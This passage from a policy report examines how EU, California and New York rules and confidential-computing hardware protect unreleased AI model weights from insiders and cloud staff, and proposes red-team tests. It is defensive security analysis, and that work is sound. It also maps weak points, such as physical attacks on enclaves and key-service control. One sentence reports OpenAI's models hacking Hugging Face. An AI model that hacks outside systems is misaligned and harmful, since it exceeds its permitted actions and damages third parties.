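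The code is similarly flexible about outside review. It lists regular independent security reviews, but the objective they serve applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a large company with a strong security team could decide that it doesn't need the reviews.

The marks below apply to the code's security measures. The staff column refers to the developer's own employees and contractors. No layer explicitly covers cloud providers' staff; at most, their coverage is implied.

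| Layer | Mark for the layer | Mark for its staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application permissions and query log | Permissions named; query log silent | Named | Approval of each person; a senior researcher among the examples of insiders |
| Operating system and cluster | Implied | Implied | Intrusion detection on all networks and devices |
| Hypervisor | Implied | Implied | Virtual machines as sandboxes; confidential computing |
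| Firmware and management controllers | Implied | Implied | Software updates; attested hardware |
| Storage, backups and keys | Storage and keys named; backups implied | Implied | Register of all copies; encryption; background checks |
| Building and hardware | Named | Implied | Data centre entry for "required personnel only" |

### What California and New York require

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

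Both the California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models must publish a framework if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same words about weights but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. A sentence promising "controls against insider threats" might be enough in California, but New York could reasonably demand more.

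The clause applies to both internal and external parties, so it covers a hypervisor engineer at Amazon without settling the dispute over how to classify cloud providers' staff. It also covers a storage administrator who may open the files but may not take them, because "unauthorized" describes the transfer rather than the person. The states go beyond RAND's levels by including modification. However, the clause doesn't cover an administrator who secretly runs the model without its filters, because doing so neither modifies nor transfers the weights. Executives who order a transfer could also argue that it was authorized. The EU code handles that case better because it lists senior management among possible insiders.

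Neither state defines "unreleased", which could cause problems. It most likely describes weights that the developer has not published for download. If it meant models that customers cannot yet use, the clause would stop applying on launch day, when the weights may be copied to more data centres. The EU code avoids this problem because its protection lasts until the developer publishes or deletes the weights.

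Based on this clause alone, all six layers and their staff count as "implied". Neither state sets a minimum level of security or requires developers to list the attackers their security should stop. But developers must do what their frameworks say, and California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, with annual revenue just over $500 million, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of that revenue in California and 0.6 percent in New York if it is a repeat violation. In California, only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and New York's law gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

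These penalties give developers a reason to write vaguely. If one administrator backs up the weights alone, a company that published a rule requiring two people to approve every backup has broken the law, while one that promised only "appropriate access controls" probably hasn't. New York's requirement for detail discourages vague writing, but its effect will depend on how strictly the state reads the frameworks. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

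In California and New York, a theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a technician sold a copy of the weights to a company that used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft. When a theft does qualify, the developer has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. The EU code treats any removal of weights by an "unauthorised actor" as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt, and a signatory must make a first report within five days of becoming aware of it.

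California's new whistleblower protections cover only a developer's employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of an insider threat team would probably qualify, but a storage administrator who noticed that she could edit the security logs might not. California's general whistleblower law would still apply to her. The new protections don't cover a cloud provider's technicians, even those who maintain the machines that hold the model weights.

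OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its own models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Anthropic's legal filing and its voluntary policy

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It was the first major developer to detail its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic mentions security only briefly, saying that the framework covers how the company protects model weights. It adds that much of the document reflects "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". Neither remark suggests that Anthropic disclosed anything new about infrastructure staff, but the announcement is too brief to rule that out.

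The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) noted that Anthropic's voluntary policy at the time listed the attackers in scope and covered third-party environments. SB 53 requires neither. A developer could therefore comply with the law while disclosing less about insiders than Anthropic already had.

However, the legal filing is harder to weaken quietly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the list of attackers from its voluntary policy. If the list had been in its compliance framework, removing it would probably have been a material change, and Anthropic would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Until the list was removed, California could have penalised Anthropic for not following it. The voluntary policy also has some legal force, because both states forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about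 how they manage catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes a measure on approval by several people. Unless that measure also covers copying the weights, the framework contains no more information about storage administrators than OpenAI's voluntary policy does.

Public documents under the EU code could be very general too. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a model text that METR wrote to fit the code, lists encryption, limits on unmonitored internal access, and "insider threat mitigations" as the protections for unreleased weights. A company that published only this would cover its hypervisor and firmware engineers only by implication.

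### Who may see the unredacted detail

| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce the risk | The framework, with redactions | The framework, with redactions |
| What a developer may remove | Details that would weaken its protections; sensitive commercial information | Details whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The same as in California |
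| Who receives the unredacted text automatically | The AI Office | Nobody | Nobody |

Signatories must give the AI Office their framework within five business days of its approval and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. They may withhold only what national security laws require them to. The model report must set out the Security Goal and all the security measures, and explain how the measures meet the goal, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's 2024 report. It must also include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows.

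The AI Office is therefore the public body most likely to know whether a developer's controls cover its cloud provider's technicians. But the code doesn't require a signatory to break its measures down by layer or job, so a report could describe them only in general terms. The AI Office can request records of the signatory's processes and main decisions, but must treat what it receives as confidential.

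In California and New York, a developer that redacts its framework must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. Outsiders could learn that a company monitors its storage administrators if it described the removed text as "details of monitoring for storage administrators", but they would learn almost nothing from "security details". The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, and the attorney general could presumably obtain it in an investigation.

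New York may eventually go further, because its law lets the office that will run it issue rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The law does not specify whether those copies must be unredacted. Its own exemption from public-records requests covers incident reports and assessments of internal use, not frameworks, so developers would probably resist sending the full text unless another exemption protected it. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. 張's *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University is to help the office review companies' frameworks.

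## Can hardware protection replace trust in infrastructure staff?

Hardware protection can stop most administrators from reading a model's weights on the machines they run, but a developer that relies on it must still trust the chip maker, the people who sign the firmware, whoever controls the decryption keys, and the programmers who write the code that handles the weights. The protection is also much weaker against someone with physical access to the machine, because chip makers exclude many physical attacks from their security guarantees.

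### How the weights reach the chip

A computer has to decrypt a model's weights to use them. Methods of calculating with encrypted data are not yet practical for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). Confidential computing therefore decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the machine's own operating system cannot read and where debugging tools do not work.

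The developer first encrypts the weights and puts them in the cloud provider's storage. A storage administrator or backup operator who copies the file can't read it, but could keep it in case the key leaks later. The developer still has to trust the staff who handled the weights before encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only how a finished model is run, and they warn that an insecure backup elsewhere may defeat the protection. They suggest destroying the unencrypted copy, or training the model inside a protected area so that nobody outside it ever has one.

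Next, the provider starts a program in the protected area, and the hardware takes a fingerprint of the code, which would change if anybody altered the program. The chip signs the fingerprint, and this signed statement is the attestation. NVIDIA fuses the signing key into its Blackwell GPUs during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. A host administrator or hypervisor engineer can load a different program, but the attestation will show the wrong fingerprint. The developer must trust the chip maker to protect the signing keys, and the people who write and sign the firmware to make sure it takes the fingerprint correctly.

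The program then sends the attestation and a one-time public key to a key service. The service checks the fingerprint against the developer's list of approved programs. If it matches, the service uses the public key to encrypt the key that unlocks the weights, so that only the program in the protected area can decrypt it. The host and network administrators cannot read this message, even though it passes through their systems.

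The developer has to trust whoever runs the key service or can edit the list. It may also have to trust whoever checks the attestation. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a reference design, the checking service can refer the evidence to NVIDIA or Intel. Cohere uses Intel's service for its Model Vault Encrypted product, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*.

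Finally, the program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model. The host's administrators can still switch the machine off, but they should not be able to read its protected memory. The remaining risk is the program itself, because code that can decrypt the weights could also send them out. Attestation does not rule this out, because it only proves which program is running.

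Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the model's owner and the cloud provider each to be able to read the source code, build the program independently, and check that the result is identical to the one in use. Otherwise, whoever builds it could add a hidden way to extract the weights. The developer must also withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws, or somebody who controls the host could start one of those instead.

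Hardware protection can also restrict staff who use management controllers, a group that neither RAND's benchmarks nor the draft SL5 standard mentions. NVIDIA says that when confidential computing is on, the H100, an earlier GPU, blocks every path from the controller to customers' data and reports only anonymous information about the card's health.

### Who controls the keys

The choice of key service largely determines whether the cloud provider's staff are shut out. The provider's own service is the most convenient choice and often has built-in support for attestation. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider then "essentially has access" to the keys and could bypass the rules for releasing them. An administrator of the developer's cloud account could also get the keys by editing those rules to give herself permission.

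A developer can instead run the key service on its own machines. This removes the provider's access to the keys, but building a secure service and checking attestations correctly are both difficult. The developer can also run the service inside the protected area, so that the keys never leave that area. RAND's SL4 benchmark effectively requires this arrangement.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a machine needs to load the weights. They also recommend logging every use of the key. A developer could use these logs to see when someone decrypted its model, which it can't learn from a query log. The developer would need to store the logs where neither its own key administrators nor the provider's staff can edit them.

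### GPUs and clusters since 2024

In 2024, RAND judged that confidential computing on GPUs was not ready for production and noted that it lacked protection against physical attack. The experts RAND interviewed still agreed overwhelmingly that it was the next strategic step for protecting weights, and RAND thought it could feasibly be implemented correctly in the near term.

NVIDIA has since extended the protection from single GPUs to groups of GPUs. A model too large for one GPU has to be split across several, which pass data to one another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of the connections between GPUs out of their 2025 paper. By then, NVIDIA supported protected servers with eight H100s. At 80 gigabytes per H100, each server had 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a 1-terabyte model would still have needed a second server or a compressed copy.

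NVIDIA's Blackwell servers encrypt the links among up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA says its newest generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, including the connections between them. It also offers "confidential bare metal", in which an AI developer operates and verifies dedicated machines itself, without having to trust the infrastructure provider. This could suit Anthropic, which is using more bare-metal machines.

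Slower performance is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential computing. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter model on a Blackwell server under 14 combinations of workload and text length. Turning on confidential computing reduced throughput by 1 to 7.5 percent, and by just under 4 percent on average. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is close to the best result and slightly better than the average.

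It is harder to find out how well the protection works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the kernel module, which connects the GPU to the operating system, as the system's only open-source component. The researchers relied on informed speculation for parts they could not test. A later study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, also found the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Both teams reported security findings to NVIDIA. A developer can check NVIDIA's signature on an attestation but must largely trust the company about what happens inside the chip.

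### Physical access

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier reports that researchers with physical access to the machines have cheaply defeated confidential computing protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

Chip makers mostly treat such attacks as outside the scope of their protection. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel repeated this position after the latest findings. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD had said the same about earlier research, although the researchers named rogue cloud employees and data centre technicians among the possible attackers. NVIDIA's threat model for the H100 includes "basic" physical attacks but excludes "sophisticated" ones, a somewhat stronger claim than RAND's 2024 assessment allowed. In its description of Rubin, NVIDIA does not claim to have closed this gap.

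Schneier objects that physical access is the very threat that secure enclaves, another name for these protected areas, are supposed to address. Chip makers can reasonably limit what they promise, since no chip can withstand every laboratory attack. But a developer that buys the technology so that it no longer has to trust a data centre's staff might easily assume that it protects against technicians too. In practice, the chip restricts what administrators can do from a keyboard, and guards, cameras and rules against working alone are still needed to restrict technicians with physical access.

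The value of the weights makes this harder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that aims to make reading protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack". Protection that makes a shop's customer records too expensive to steal may not deter a thief who wants a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Some attacks that need no physical access are also out of scope. A host administrator may be able to learn something about a protected program by observing how it uses the machine. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to research on Intel processors, classes the demonstrated techniques as known behaviour outside AMD's own threat model and advises programmers to write code that reveals less. An administrator is unlikely to recover terabytes of weights this way, but might recover a decryption key, which is much shorter.

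RAND has since proposed designing the building and the machines together. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities for running trained models at SL5, with strictly separated systems and one-way data connections. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components.

This partly answers the question Thiergart left open in 2025 of whether developers could run models for users at SL5. RAND thinks they can, using proven technology, but only with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a popular chatbot, so most users' requests would still go to more ordinary data centres.

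### What NCC Group reviewed at Amazon

Amazon's Nitro System is the best-documented attempt to keep a cloud provider's operators away from customers' data. Nobody can log in to its hosts, and according to AWS, even operators with the highest privileges can maintain a host only through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

Under this design, Amazon's engineers can't log in to a production machine to investigate a rare fault. They have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware. Amazon's willingness to accept this inconvenience makes its claim somewhat more credible, since a company that kept a secret login for emergencies would have less need for the separate hardware.

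In the last quarter of 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design of its Nitro system. The review focused on AWS's claims about the interfaces operators use to manage Nitro (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). NCC Group found "no gaps" that would compromise the claims "as a matter of design". In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Amazon vice president Anthony Liguori lists seven statements that the review supported. The table sorts them by the staff they would restrict.

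| Staff | What the seven statements cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Host operators | No login to the host; no administrative command that reads customer content; every command needs permission and leaves a log entry | Whether production machines always match the design |
| Storage administrators | No access to content on the host's own storage or on encrypted EBS disks (Amazon's network disks) | Other storage services; control of the keys |
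| Network engineers | No access to encrypted data in transit | Unencrypted traffic |
| Hypervisor and firmware engineers | Nobody can put code directly on a host, which accepts only tested and signed software | The people who write, test and sign that software |
| Data centre technicians | Possibly data on a stolen drive | Physical access to a running machine |
| Staff who maintain AI accelerators | Nothing specific | The accelerator's memory, firmware and connections |

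The review is good evidence that Amazon designed Nitro to shut out an individual host operator. It is weaker evidence about the machines that run frontier models today, because it predates Blackwell and Rubin and none of its seven statements covers accelerators. It also examined the architecture, to see whether the design supports Amazon's claims. A team that tried to break into production machines might find mistakes in how Amazon built or configured them.

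Nitro restricts the people who run the host, but not everyone who can log in to the virtual machine. If a developer rents the machine, the developer's own administrators may still be able to read the weights. Amazon offers Nitro Enclaves for this problem. These protected areas have their own memory and processor cores, and they support attestation. If a model is sold through Bedrock, the engineers who run Bedrock also need restrictions, such as Mantle's.

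### Designs from Anthropic, Google, Apple and Microsoft

Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes how to build such a system, but it does not claim that Anthropic runs Claude this way. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for running models confidentially, calls the paper a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy. The Anthropic paper is therefore more useful as a list of questions to ask a cloud provider than as evidence about Anthropic's current security.

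The paper only partly supports Habryka, who cited it as a sign that present data centres fall short. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical access among the risks built into the hardware that a developer buys, but they did not assess any particular data centre. They also name Nitro as an example of restricted operator access and note that a third party verified it. They say that the confidential computing products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide "some of the guarantees" a full system needs.

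Google and Apple have built confidential systems mainly to protect users' data. *OpenPcc* criticises Google's system, Private AI Compute, as hard to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor a finished program for outsiders to inspect. According to NVIDIA, Apple plans to use NVIDIA GPUs to help expand its system, Private Cloud Compute. Microsoft sells confidential virtual machines on Azure, which a developer could use as one part of its own design.

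The same hardware can protect weights. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that if a company decrypts its weights only inside the protected area, a thief has to break the same protection that keeps users' questions private. Companies have a commercial reason to make that protection strong because customers want privacy.

A system can protect users' questions well and still leave the model's weights exposed to the company's own staff. The questions go straight into the protected area, but the weights may have passed through training clusters, test systems and backups first.

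### Does present cloud design stop the operator?

Defenders of the cloud providers argue that good design has already removed the individual operator as a threat. NCC Group's review supports them fairly well for operators who work only through software on machines built like Nitro. The providers also have experience with strict controls on insiders, because they run classified systems for the US government. However, those systems are separate from ordinary commercial data centres and use staff with security clearances, so they are weak evidence about the machines that serve a public chatbot.

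Published research and the limits chip makers place on what their protections cover support Habryka's argument that current data centres can't withstand people with unlimited access to the hardware. But few technicians have unlimited access. A technician acting alone has only a short visit, works under a camera, and has colleagues who may notice a missing server. Research teams can defeat a chip on a laboratory bench, but that doesn't show how often a technician would succeed during a shift.

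A team with the provider's backing is still the hardest to defend against, because the provider may control parts of the system that the developer has to trust. Amazon designs Nitro, signs its software and offers the key-management service that many of its customers use. An attestation is weak evidence that a provider hasn't tampered with the system if the provider can change both the hardware and the software that produce it.

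A developer can reduce this risk by using protected chips from another manufacturer and keeping the keys in a service outside the provider's control. A provider-backed team could not then release the keys by editing a rule or signing new host software. But the team would still have the machine in its building, so the developer would be relying on the chip's resistance to physical attack, which chip makers promise least about.

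### What an independent test would need

Nobody has published a test that would settle the disagreement for machines that hold frontier weights. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) describes threats and gaps in AI data centres and gives basic recommendations, but it is too general to establish whether a particular provider's staff could steal a model.

Testers would need to attack the same type of machine that runs the real model, including its accelerators, connections, firmware and key service. They could use a decoy model of the same size, so that a successful theft would do no harm. A red team like the one in RAND's SL3 benchmark could do this, but to decide between the two positions it would have to start from several different jobs:

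| Starting position | What the testers receive | What a successful theft would show |
|---|---|---|
| Host operator | The most powerful account and all normal maintenance tools | The design has not removed the individual operator |
| Storage or key administrator | The encrypted weights, or permission to manage the keys | Encryption does not protect against the people who run it |
| Hypervisor or firmware engineer | Permission to propose changes to reviewers who don't know about the test | Code review and signing do not stop a dishonest engineer |
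| Data centre technician | A normal shift with a running machine, under the usual guards and cameras | The developer still has to trust individual technicians |
| Team with the provider's backing | Unlimited time with the machine, and control of guards, logs and software signing | The developer still has to trust the provider as a company |

The testers should also record whether the developer noticed each attempt without the provider's help. If only the provider's logs reveal a theft, the developer has no independent warning in the last case.

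A developer or regulator should help set the scope of the review, since a provider that pays for its own review can leave out the hardest questions. The published results could list the testers' starting positions, the hardware tested, the time allowed and the outcomes, while the methods stay confidential. A developer that runs the same model in several clouds would need results for each one, because a thief can choose the weakest.

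Showing that a protection is strong takes many failed attacks, though one successful theft is enough to show that it can fail. RAND's lowest feasibility score covers attacks with up to a 20 percent chance of success. To show with 95 percent confidence that an attack's chance is below that limit, a provider would need about 14 independent failed attempts in a row, by teams as capable as the attackers in question. If the true chance were 20 percent, 14 attempts would all fail only about 4 percent of the time. The provider would also need to retest after major changes to the hardware or firmware.
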